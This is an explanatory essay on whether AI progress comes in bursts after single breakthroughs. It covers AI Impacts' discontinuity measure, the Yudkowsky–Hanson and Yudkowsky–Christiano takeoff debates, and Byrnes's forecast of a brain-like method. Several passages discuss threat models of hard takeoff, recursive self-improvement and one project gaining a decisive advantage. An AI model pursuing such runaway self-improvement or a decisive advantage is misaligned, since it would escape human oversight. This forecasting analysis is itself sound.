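# Does AI progress come in bursts after single breakthroughs?

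## What it means for a field to advance in bursts

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has advanced unevenly. Programs that recognise what is in a photograph improved slowly for decades, then quickly after 2012, when AlexNet, a system from three researchers at the University of Toronto, far outperformed earlier systems. Progress in language processing also sped up a few years later. Researchers at Google published a design called the transformer in 2017, and by 2020 GPT-3, a program that OpenAI built on that design, could translate, answer questions and write plausible news stories. In both fields, results improved faster after one method proved effective and most researchers adopted it.

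Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that AI far beyond human ability would probably be fatal for humanity, expect more breakthroughs. In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they write that AI may need further insights like the one behind AlexNet before it can automate scientific research, including AI research, and that they expect researchers to find those insights. Other writers attribute progress over the same years to thousands of small improvements, or to much greater spending on computing power.

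The disagreement matters for forecasting because, if fields normally advance in bursts, the trend of the last few years is a weak guide to the next few, and one company could get far ahead of the rest. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, writes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that a large jump in progress would arguably have to come before any one party could use AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

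### Networks, compute and benchmarks

Almost all the systems in this debate are neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a "weight", adds up the results and passes a number on. For example, a network might take in a photograph as a grid of pixel values and output a label such as "cat". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the early layers pick out edges and basic shapes, and the deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

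Developers find a network's weights by training it rather than setting them by hand. They feed the network examples, and an algorithm measures how wrong each output is and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over millions of examples turns a network that guesses at random into one that is usually right.

A network's architecture is its layout, meaning which units connect to which and how. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture. A transformer instead uses a mechanism called attention, which calculates how relevant each word in a passage is to each of the others. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a network, and researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Two networks with the same architecture can differ a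 thousandfold in compute, and the one with more will usually perform better if it also has enough data. So when a new system does well, the credit may belong to its architecture, its data, its compute or the engineering that made it run, and much of the dispute about bursts is over how to divide that credit.

A benchmark is a fixed test used to score successive systems, such as a set of photographs with known labels. Most of the curves that people argue over come from benchmarks. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cautions in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) that benchmarks can overstate a model's performance, especially when the tests are narrow, flawed or easy to game. Scores are also capped, so if one system labels 98% of the photographs correctly, its successor can gain at most two points, however much better it is.

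### Three claims that people run together

In this report, a breakthrough is a single identifiable discovery or demonstration that changes which methods a field uses. A burst is a limited period after a breakthrough in which the field improves clearly faster than before. Lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. The economist Robin Hanson often applies the term to innovation, and Issawiki's *Lumpiness* explains it similarly.

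With these words it is possible to pull apart three claims:

- (a) A field speeds up after a breakthrough.
- (b) Most of a field's progress traces back to a few breakthroughs.
- (c) One breakthrough could start an acceleration that sustains itself, because the improved AI does the next round of AI research.

A field can speed up after a breakthrough even if most of its progress doesn't come from breakthroughs. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, accepts in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* that machine vision made a leap in 2012 with AlexNet. But he says AlexNet's architecture and training algorithm would have looked very familiar to Yann LeCun, who was training networks of the same family in 1989. Karpathy thinks computing infrastructure and software limited the field, and he is inclined to credit the leap to thousands of engineers. A successful demonstration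 also attracts people and money. Yudkowsky and Soares put private investment in AI in 2025 at more than twenty times its 2012 level, and that much more money might well speed up the field even if every later advance were small.

A field can advance in bursts without its advances speeding up later research. In 1986 and 1987, physicists found a new family of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, and the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose from around 30 kelvin to above 90. A couple of discoveries thus account for a large part of the field's progress, but a better superconductor can't do the research needed to find the next one. A feedback loop can start only if the research produces something that can do useful research in the same field, and AI is unusual in that it might. Even then, the loop could slow down if each round of improvement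 made the next round harder by more than it made the researchers better.

AI that improves AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, doesn't depend on a breakthrough either. It could begin after a hundred modest advances. The burst in image recognition after AlexNet is evidence for (a) but only weak evidence for anything else, so someone who cites AlexNet as a reason to expect self-improving AI still has to supply most of the argument.

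### Measuring a jump in years

"Sudden" is a vague word, and AI Impacts has a way of putting a number on it. A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, and its size is given in those years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation:

size = (gain since the last record ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last record

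Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stands still for a century and then makes up the lost ground at once shows no discontinuity. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of ten years or more "substantial" and those of a hundred or more "large". It adds the word "robust" when a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from the earlier trend and is not just noise.

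Suppose the best system on an image benchmark labels 70% of the pictures correctly, and the top score then rises 2 points a year, reaching 80% after five years. In the sixth year, a new system scores 92%. That 12-point rise equals six years of progress at the earlier rate. Since it took one year, AI Impacts would call it a five-year discontinuity, which falls short of the ten-year threshold.

The answer changes on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The share of wrong labels fell from 30% to 20% over the first five years, a factor of 1.5, and then from 20% to 8% in the sixth year, a factor of 2.5. At the earlier pace, a fall by a factor of 2.5 would have taken 5 × ln 2.5 ÷ ln 1.5 years, or about 11.3 years.

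| Same results, expressed as | Start | Year 5 | Year 6 | Years of earlier progress in the jump | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per cent correct | 70 | 80 | 92 | 6 | 5 years |
| Per cent correct, log scale | 70 | 80 | 92 | 5.2 | 4.2 years |
| Per cent wrong, log scale | 30 | 20 | 8 | 11.3 | 10.3 years |
| Pictures labelled per mistake | 3.3 | 5 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 21.5 years |

None of these scales gives the true size of the jump. Someone sorting holiday photographs may care about the percentage of correct labels, while a hospital reading scans has more reason to care about the number of scans between mistakes. A person who wants the jump to look large or small can usually find a reasonable scale that makes it look that way, so it helps to check whether a result holds on several. AI Impacts did this for AlexNet and found a jump of less than ten years of progress on each scale, though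 it had only two years of earlier results to compare against.

The choice of curve can matter even more than this. AI Impacts treats trends as linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, which its researchers judge by eye. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity as it approaches a finite date. The same ship is 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

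This measure gives no finite size for the first increase in a quantity that has always been zero, because that increase equals infinitely many years of past progress. AI Impacts treats these cases separately, since every new product creates one (the first scooter of a given brand, for example) and most are of no interest. It suggests checking instead whether there was a jump in a broader quantity that people were already improving, such as the cost of a short trip across town.

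### Jumps, changes of pace and plain speed

A discontinuity is a step in a curve, and a burst is a stretch where the curve is steeper. Either can occur alone. If the invented benchmark had risen 12 points in one year and then gone back to 2 points a year, it would have had a small discontinuity and little or no burst.

In the opposite case, a benchmark that has been rising 2 points a year might then rise 6 points a year for five years, from 40 to 70. The first fast year delivers three years of progress in one, a discontinuity of two years, and the second produces no larger one. AI Impacts starts a new trend after two surprising results in a row, so from then on 6 points a year is the expected rate. The method therefore registers almost nothing, although the field has made fifteen years of progress at the old rate in five. If nobody had run the test between the start and end of those five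 years, the same progress would have appeared as one leap of 30 points and counted as a ten-year discontinuity, so sparse records make bursts look like jumps.

Land speed records are a nearly pure example of a change in pace. AI Impacts found that around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, the record went from gaining 1.8 miles per hour each year to gaining 164. Yet no single run was more than ten years ahead of a straight line fitted through all the records. A search for discontinuities can therefore find none in a field that has just been transformed, so their rarity doesn't by itself rule out bursts.

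Progress can also be fast without departing from its trend, as when a quantity doubles every year for decades. Recursive self-improvement might look like this up close. AI Impacts notes that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but that it would feel much like one to people living through it if the steps sped up enough.

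A large discontinuity can happen without a large discovery. In 1919 two British airmen made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, at about four times the speed of the fastest liners, and AI Impacts counts this as more than a century of progress in the speed of the crossing. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years, but none of that progress affected the Atlantic record until they had the range to cross the ocean, and then all of it did at once. Ordinary improvements could produce the same kind of jump in AI if a system needs several abilities together before it is useful for a job.

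### A jump to advanced AI and an explosion after it

Discussions of AI risk often focus on a "hard takeoff", a phrase people use for two different events. One is a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever intellectual work a person can. The other is an explosion of progress after AGI. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called the first "sudden emergence" and the second "explosive aftermath". Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* describes a scenario in which AI systems remain mostly inconsequential until an extremely capable one appears. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* describes what might follow, with systems improving extremely rapidly from the first highly capable one to superintelligence, far beyond any human.

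In a podcast interview with Howie Lempel, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel described the picture behind the classic arguments for AI risk as a "brain in a box". In this picture, there are only narrow programs for years, and they change the world rather little. Then, over perhaps a day or a month, one system appears that is about as clever as a person in most respects. Garfinkel complained that the classic arguments focus on the intelligence explosion and take this jump for granted.

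He contrasted this with what he called smooth expansion, in which AI systems become able to do some new tasks each year and individual systems gradually become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it is already far better than people at most tasks, and many other very capable systems exist. He also attributed to his colleague Eric Drexler the view that people may overestimate the role of very general systems, and that specialised ones may continue to do most of the work.

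Events since 2020 look more like smooth expansion than like the sudden arrival of a "brain in a box". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, almost a billion people were already using general-purpose AI, and the leading systems could pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine while still failing at some basic tasks. Any future jump will therefore start from a world where AI already matters. This does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Its cause would be AI doing AI research well enough to speed that research up, and AI could reach that point through many years of small gains as well as through one leap.

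## The case that single discoveries set off bursts

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares credit new architectures with overcoming several long-standing obstacles in AI. Programs struggled for decades to tell a cat from a car, until AlexNet. They still played Go poorly after the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, until DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves, and DeepMind then used the same algorithm in AlphaZero, which also mastered chess and shogi. Early chatbots could barely hold a conversation, until GPT-3. Yudkowsky and Soares expect further breakthroughs to overcome any remaining obstacles, both because of this history and because far more people now work on them.

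They are less committed to breakthroughs than the list suggests. They say present methods might reach superintelligence with minor adjustments, without another breakthrough like AlexNet. Their example of a remaining obstacle, as of July 2025, was the video game Pokémon, which AI systems played badly because it requires long-term memory and consistent planning. They thought the labs were probably on track to find new architectures that were better at both.

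The obstacle has since shrunk, but without a new architecture. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, described the leading language models, which still use the 2017 design, as able to carry out many long, complicated tasks without human oversight. So Yudkowsky and Soares seem right that obstacles tend to fall, but less right about why. Their list also includes only problems that researchers solved. A fairer list would add unsolved problems and those solved through many small improvements, without a famous system.

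Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's business in China, argued at an October 2018 event reported by Quartz that AI had produced only one breakthrough in seventy years: deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He called programs that diagnosed cancer or played Go "mere applications" of it, and told the audience not to expect "a renaissance age with a zillion discoveries".

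Lee considers much the same events as Yudkowsky and Soares but makes nearly the opposite forecast. If the transformer is just another deep network, their list contains only one breakthrough, and one in seventy years is little reason to expect another soon. If the transformer counts as a separate discovery, Lee was already wrong when he spoke, because Google had published it the year before. Even by Lee's definition, progress need not be slow without new breakthroughs. GPT-3 and the systems built since came after his talk, and they all use deep learning.

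### What AlphaGo Zero showed

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on a shared blog about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Years later, in October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, and Yudkowsky thought it settled part of the argument in his favour.

AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules of Go, whereas earlier versions of AlphaGo had first trained on games between human experts. Its neural network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search program uses those suggestions to look ahead, and the move it chooses is usually better than the network's first guess. The network then trains on the search program's choices and the results of the games, which improves its guesses and therefore the next round of search. After three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero was better than any human, and it became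 the strongest version of AlphaGo up to that time.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, recalled Hanson arguing that architecture matters less than accumulated knowledge and specialised components, which many companies would have to build up over time. That would make it hard for any one lab to race ahead. But DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, simplified the architecture from two networks to one, and produced a stronger player. Computer Go had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond human level in about two years, without any program improving its own code. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

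He accepted that Go is a closed world, where a program can practice without limit by playing itself. But he answered that people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days.

Hanson had already replied to a similar argument about the original AlphaGo. He wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that one innovation by a small team can sometimes greatly improve a single product, though gains that big are rare. A Go program, he argued, has about the scope of a single product, while an AI able to do most of the work in an economy would have a scope more like a nation's. Nations grow much more steadily than firms because their growth combines the work of many teams. By this argument, a leap in Go was not obviously unusual for software and was weak evidence of how broader systems would develop.

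In response to AlphaGo Zero, Hanson argued that one big advance in AI shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often such advances happen, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how often big earthquakes happen. He added that two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI research produces an average of one huge advance per decade if it is like other research and five if it is unusually lumpy, and that these advances arrive at random.

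| What a decade contains | Chance if AI is ordinary | Chance if AI is lumpy | Odds of "lumpy" multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one huge advance | 63% | 99% | 1.6 |
| At least two | 26% | 96% | 3.6 |

If someone began by thinking the lumpy view ten times less likely than the ordinary one, two huge advances would raise their estimate of it, but they would still think it nearly three times less likely. A third or fourth advance would raise their estimate further.

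It is also unclear which events should count. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero came from one team pursuing one line of work, so they are hardly independent examples. AlexNet and the transformer are better candidates, but AI Impacts found that AlexNet's jump equaled less than ten years of earlier progress. Even if everyone agreed on two huge advances, they would show only that AI research is lumpier than most. Hanson would still want evidence that a single advance can cover a large part of what an economy does.

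When Yudkowsky complained that nothing short of the end of the world seemed able to change Hanson's mind, Hanson proposed a test. In most disciplines, citations follow the same distribution once you divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year. Hanson argued that if machine learning depended on a few huge advances, its citations should be more concentrated in a few papers than those of other fields, and he expected that they wouldn't be. The test is reasonable but indirect, because papers also get cited for being fashionable.

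### A simpler algorithm still to be found

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, gives the most detailed account of how a future breakthrough could set off a very fast burst. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that superintelligence will come from a more brain-like method and never from language models.

His main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer sheet, has roughly 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building it have to fit into about 25,000 genes, which also specify the rest of the body. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one design, which evolution barely changed after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Nobody knows how the algorithm works. Byrnes concludes that there is a powerful and fairly simple way of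 learning that AI researchers haven't found.

He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system of human ability from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that went into the largest language models of 2022. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, so his guess implies roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, which tens of thousands of groups could afford.

He also expects the last stage before superintelligence to be short. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, which is an easy way to acquire a great deal of human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to learn everything for itself, as AlphaZero did, and people would ignore it until it could do something that language models couldn't. Byrnes argues that by then its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems, because any problem that could keep it from superintelligence would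 also have kept it from getting that far. He puts the remaining research at 0 to 30 person-years and the remaining time at two years or less. A single training run might even take it the rest of the way. He thinks the system could reach superintelligence before it did any work on its own code.

Byrnes makes clear that these figures are guesses. The compute estimate is the easiest to challenge. A human brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take about 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. His estimate therefore holds only if intelligence doesn't need most of that detail. He also concedes that very profitable inventions rarely go undiscovered long after they become possible.

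Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made the most damaging objection in a comment on the post. He argued that researchers will have a poor version of the new method before a good one, and will run the poor version in enormous data centres. He concluded that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will have used a far larger cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research. Greenblatt also doubted that a method is quick to develop just because its core is simple. He thought a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet they took years to build.

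Byrnes answered that a poor version would do nothing impressive, so nobody would notice it. He compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played decently but not as well as the best people. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison weakens Byrnes's case. If it holds, language models will already do a substantial share of human work when the new method arrives, and the method will then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best humans. That would still be a burst, but a very different one from a superintelligence appearing in somebody's basement.

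Another commenter questioned the all-or-nothing picture of the brain. They argued that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that each help a little. Researchers might find several of these parts, build something mediocre, and then spend years finding the rest. Byrnes's defenders replied that engineers developed the steam engine gradually, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Either outcome is possible, depending on the order in which researchers find the parts.

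Byrnes kept to his forecast in 2026, with some adjustments. In February he granted that language models had gone further than he would have guessed. He stopped saying they would "plateau" and instead said they might keep improving in many ways but never match people in others.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimated that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 had made training less than ten times more efficient. He excluded the transformer itself, the best settings for it, better data and several other kinds of improvement. If he is right, researchers got close to the limit of what the algorithm could do fairly soon after they had the main idea. He expects this to happen again, but called the history weak evidence for that and said he had never trained a language model. Within days of publishing the estimate, he raised it from three-to-fivefold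 to tenfold in response to readers' comments.

Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize, to show that a solution can exist for a long time without anyone finding it, and he added that the solution need not be complicated. Then in November 2026, Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof supports Byrnes's first point, because decades of effort and a large reward had failed to produce it. But it runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, so it is a poor example of a simple idea that everyone had missed.

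The proof also weakens his claim that language models are the same general kind of research tool as search engines. His main claim still stands because it concerns long, open-ended projects, such as building a company from scratch to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. Understanding AI likewise raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

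### When the next breakthrough might come

Byrnes is no longer unusual in expecting a new method to matter. According to Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2026 that he would bet on another architecture that improves on current ones as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs, the networks that preceded it in language processing. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and says the field has returned to an age of research.

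None of them can say when the discovery will come, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that nobody can, using an example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The next morning, Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*, went for a walk in London and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits a nucleus and releases more neutrons that hit other nuclei.

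The story is good evidence that a leading expert can be sure something is impossible the day before someone sees how to do it. But if breakthroughs are that hard to predict, nobody can promise that one is near. The story also doesn't show that the result follows quickly. Szilard had a principle but no element that he knew would work. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, more than nine years after the walk. Physicists who followed the field had almost four years of warning after the Berlin experiment. Nor is the story evidence that such discoveries are common, since Russell chose it because it is so striking, and many other things that experts dismissed as moonshine still haven't been achieved.

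In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues against people who think there is no hurry because AI needs a new method. He makes a rough estimate of when one might arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the law's usual form, a method that has led for T years has a T ÷ (T + t) chance of leading for at least t more. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally important successor within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the corresponding figures are sixteen years and about five.

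The same formula gives a 25% chance that the transformer will have no such successor for another 27 years. Its only input is the method's age, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough. In Alexander's own list of landmarks, 43 years separate multi-layer networks (1967) from deep learning (2010), but only two separate chatbots (2022) from models that reason at length (2024). His calculation is therefore a weak forecast, though it is enough to refute people who say there is no hurry.

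Alexander agrees with Byrnes that a new method could spread quickly once someone found it. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time building up the compute they now have. He disagrees about what would happen next, arguing that the big labs have little reason to risk trying other approaches while language models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stopped, they would spend a few confused months trying ideas they already had, and progress would then resume from the same point at about the same rate.

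If so, a breakthrough could be essential and still cause no burst, because it would keep an existing trend going. Alexander offers no measurements to support this, and AlexNet is a difficult case for his view because progress in image recognition did not continue at its old pace after 2012.

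## The case that progress is the sum of many steps

Alexander suggests that a breakthrough can arrive without changing the pace of progress. If so, something else must set the pace. Hanson and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, think it is the accumulation of many improvements, most of them small. Other writers think it is computing power and the money that pays for it. Many people think both explanations are partly right, but the two lead to different forecasts if the money stops growing.

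### Hanson on small innovations

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson uses locomotives as an example. A plot of the speed or energy efficiency of the world's best locomotive at each date since about 1800 isn't perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total rise. Hanson says that research on innovation generally finds a few big advances and a great many little ones, with most of the value in the little ones.

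A big idea usually needs many smaller ones before it is much use. Richard Trevithick's steam locomotive of 1804 hauled ten tons of iron through a Welsh valley, but it kept breaking the track. Because the smaller ideas take years to develop, even a breakthrough tends to raise performance gradually.

Hanson thinks intelligence works the same way. Most of the tools people learn at school or work are specific, and he thinks these hold most of the value. If a mind is also a large collection of specific tools, improving it means improving them bit by bit. Someone who expects a few huge discoveries is in effect assuming that intelligence is simple. A theory of intelligence with ten parts could be simple, and each part would be a big discovery, but a theory with 100,000 parts couldn't be simple. Hanson suspects that people like this assumption because they picture intelligence as whatever the mathematician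 John von Neumann had more of, and imagine that he was better in five ways rather than 100,000.

He also gives the obvious reply that researchers may have found only small things so far because they haven't yet reached the "mother lode". He can't rule this out, but he sees no reason in the history of firms, nations or living things to expect it. Byrnes tries to give a reason with his argument from the human cortex.

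Lumpiness matters to Hanson because it affects how much warning people will get. Suppose advanced AI is 200 years away on average. If it needs one huge discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is about 1 in 200. If it needs many steps, each of which can start only after the previous one is done, an early surprise is much less likely. The table assumes equal steps that arrive at random.

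| Steps remaining | Average time per step | Chance of finishing within 50 years | Standard deviation of the total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 22% | 200 years |
| 4 | 50 years | 2% | 100 years |
| 100 | 2 years | practically zero | 20 years |

The last row fits Hanson's remark that a smooth process might take 10% more or less time than expected.

Hanson thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. That now looks much too long, given what language models can do. But his estimate could be wrong even if he was right that progress isn't lumpy. If human-level AI takes 100 steps and the average total wait is 10 years, each step takes about five weeks and the standard deviation of the total is one year, so progress can be both smooth and very fast. Hanson based his estimate on asking experienced researchers how far their own specialities had come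 in twenty years. He said this would stop being a good guide if the tools, people and incentives changed, and they have changed a great deal.

After the interview came out, a reader asked Hanson whether image recognition and machine translation were evidence of lumpiness. Error rates on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, had fallen by more than ten percentage points in four years, mostly because researchers had scaled up one type of network. Hanson answered that the progress looked much less unusual given the hardware and other resources that had gone into it. He added that some part of any large field always moves faster than the rest, so one has to ask whether the fast part is unusually big.

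The area of fast progress was still fairly small in 2019, but it has since grown to include writing, programming and mathematics, largely through one architecture. By Hanson's own test, this strengthens the evidence against his view. Yudkowsky had already raised a similar objection in a transcribed debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), saying that GPT-3 was far more general than Hanson's view allowed for.

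Hanson could reply that a language model learns an enormous number of specific facts and skills, so its intelligence still consists of many small pieces. That may well be true, but the model learns all the pieces through one training method, and a better method could improve most of them at once, which he thought unlikely.

### Christiano on crowded fields

Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work. The second is that the more valuable something would be, the more people are already working on it. He is slightly less sure of the second because it is a claim about how people behave. Together, the premises imply that in a big industry like machine learning or semiconductors, somebody has probably already tried the easy ideas with large effects, and further progress will come from a lot of hard work.

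On this view, leaps can still happen in neglected fields. The Wright brothers could get ahead of everyone else partly because there was little money in aeroplanes and few people were trying to build them. Christiano gives a similar explanation for Go, which had mostly been worked on by lone programmers before a large team at DeepMind took it up. He guessed that the playing strength of Go programs would rise fairly smoothly if plotted against research spending, though he said he didn't know the history in detail. In 2021 he estimated that about $10 billion a year was spent on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected spending to reach trillions before AI transformed the world. Anyone trying to leap ahead then would be competing with all the work that money had funded.

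If he is right, bursts should become rarer and smaller as AI attracts more money. A burst in 2012, when the field was small, fits his view fairly well, but equally large bursts in the 2020s would be a serious problem for it.

Yudkowsky agrees that valuable things often take a lot of work, but says "a lot" may mean 20 or 200 people rather than $100 billion. He says teams of core researchers often gain little from growing past about 50, and beyond that size more money doesn't necessarily buy better ideas. A small group can also know a "secret", an important fact that hardly anyone else has noticed. The Wright brothers, for example, concentrated on stability and built a wind tunnel while their rivals had other priorities.

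Yudkowsky's more serious objection is that something with 95% of the ingredients often has almost none of the effect, because it falls short of a threshold. Christiano, by contrast, expects a slightly worse version of any powerful AI to come slightly earlier and to be nearly as useful. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. Nor did the Wrights build slightly slower aeroplanes before their first successful one.

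He also uses the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago, to show how a tiny change can have an enormous effect. If each neutron in such a pile leads to 0.999 new ones on average, a chain that starts with one neutron produces about 1,000 in all and dies out. If the average is 1.001, the expected number of neutrons doubles about every 700 generations.

The reactor example also supports Christiano's view. Enrico Fermi's team took measurements as it added each layer and knew roughly which one would start the reaction. The output changed abruptly, but anyone tracking the right measurement could see the change coming. Alexander gives a similar example in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. Someone publishes a minor paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is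 transformed the year it goes from 66 to 200. The change might seem sudden to people watching society, even though the IQ grew at the same rate throughout.

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a sudden jump is human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people, but they have made no progress towards a space programme. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, so an easy improvement could go unused for millions of years. AI companies are trying to make useful systems and would pick up such an improvement quickly. Alexander compares evolution to the rare company that makes excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department, so its sales shoot up when it finally does.

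Alexander found this convincing enough to give the chimpanzee comparison little weight. I would qualify this in Yudkowsky's favor, because AI developers don't always aim directly at the abilities they end up with. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and Yudkowsky points out that many abilities seemed to appear all at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes challenges the argument in a different way, by listing simple inventions that people could have made much earlier: wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat and, more tentatively, the nuclear chain reaction. The torpedo bat, which caught on in 2025, has its thickest part closer to where the batter usually hits the ball.

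These cases show that a reward doesn't always lead people to the right idea, but none of them quite fits Christiano's claim, which is about small ideas with huge immediate effects in well-funded fields. Luggage companies employed few researchers. The bat comes closest because baseball teams pay heavily for small advantages, but it offers only a small advantage. Bitcoin came from an area of cryptography with little money in it, and a coin was worth less than a dollar for its first two years. The chain reaction changed the world, but the first reactor came nine years after Szilard's idea.

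A harder problem for Christiano is deciding what counts as a field. Few people were building aeroplanes in 1903, but plenty were working on balloons and airships. If a small team built superintelligence with an obscure method, someone could always say afterwards that although many people worked on AI, few worked on that method. That would mean no evidence could count against the argument.

Christiano gives a testable answer. He says that new methods usually start out worse than old ones, and that in a big field people notice them and invest heavily well before they take the lead, so outsiders can watch them catching up. He allows that a team might do 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, which would look like a leap from outside, but he thought such cases were becoming rarer.

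Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how to apply this to Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in 2021. Yudkowsky thought it had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was a much better demonstration than anything before it but still almost useless. In his view, whether the world sees a jump depends on when somebody builds the first version. If that happens before the technology is good enough to be a big deal, people see it improve gradually. He predicted a series of poor coding assistants, each a little better than the last, which is a fair description of the next few years.

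Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, but according to Alexander, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### Compute and money as the cause

Hanson's remark about hardware suggests a different explanation. If progress in image recognition looks ordinary once you account for the resources behind it, those resources may have caused most of it. In that case, spending would have produced the same overall progress even without the famous discoveries.

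Henshall (2023) argues in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* that AI progress follows predictably from compute, data and algorithms rather than from flashes of insight. The Perceptron Mark I, a neural network from 1957, learned to tell whether a card had a mark on its left or right side, and its training took about 700,000 operations. By the time of GPT-4, 66 years later, the number of training operations had doubled roughly 65 times. Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would account for about half of those doublings.

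Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research organisation Epoch, told Henshall that until around 2010, researchers concentrated on new techniques, and compute grew mainly because chips got cheaper. Researchers then realised that bigger models didn't bring the diminishing returns most of them had expected, and developers began to spend much more.

On this view, researchers find new methods when they need them. Alexander expects the big labs to do this if language models stop improving with scale. He also argues in Astral Codex Ten that the time between major advances stays roughly constant, because a growing number of researchers offsets the growing difficulty of finding something new. Epoch had forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026, but Sevilla similarly expected them to find a way around the shortage, partly because they had never had much reason to look for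 one.

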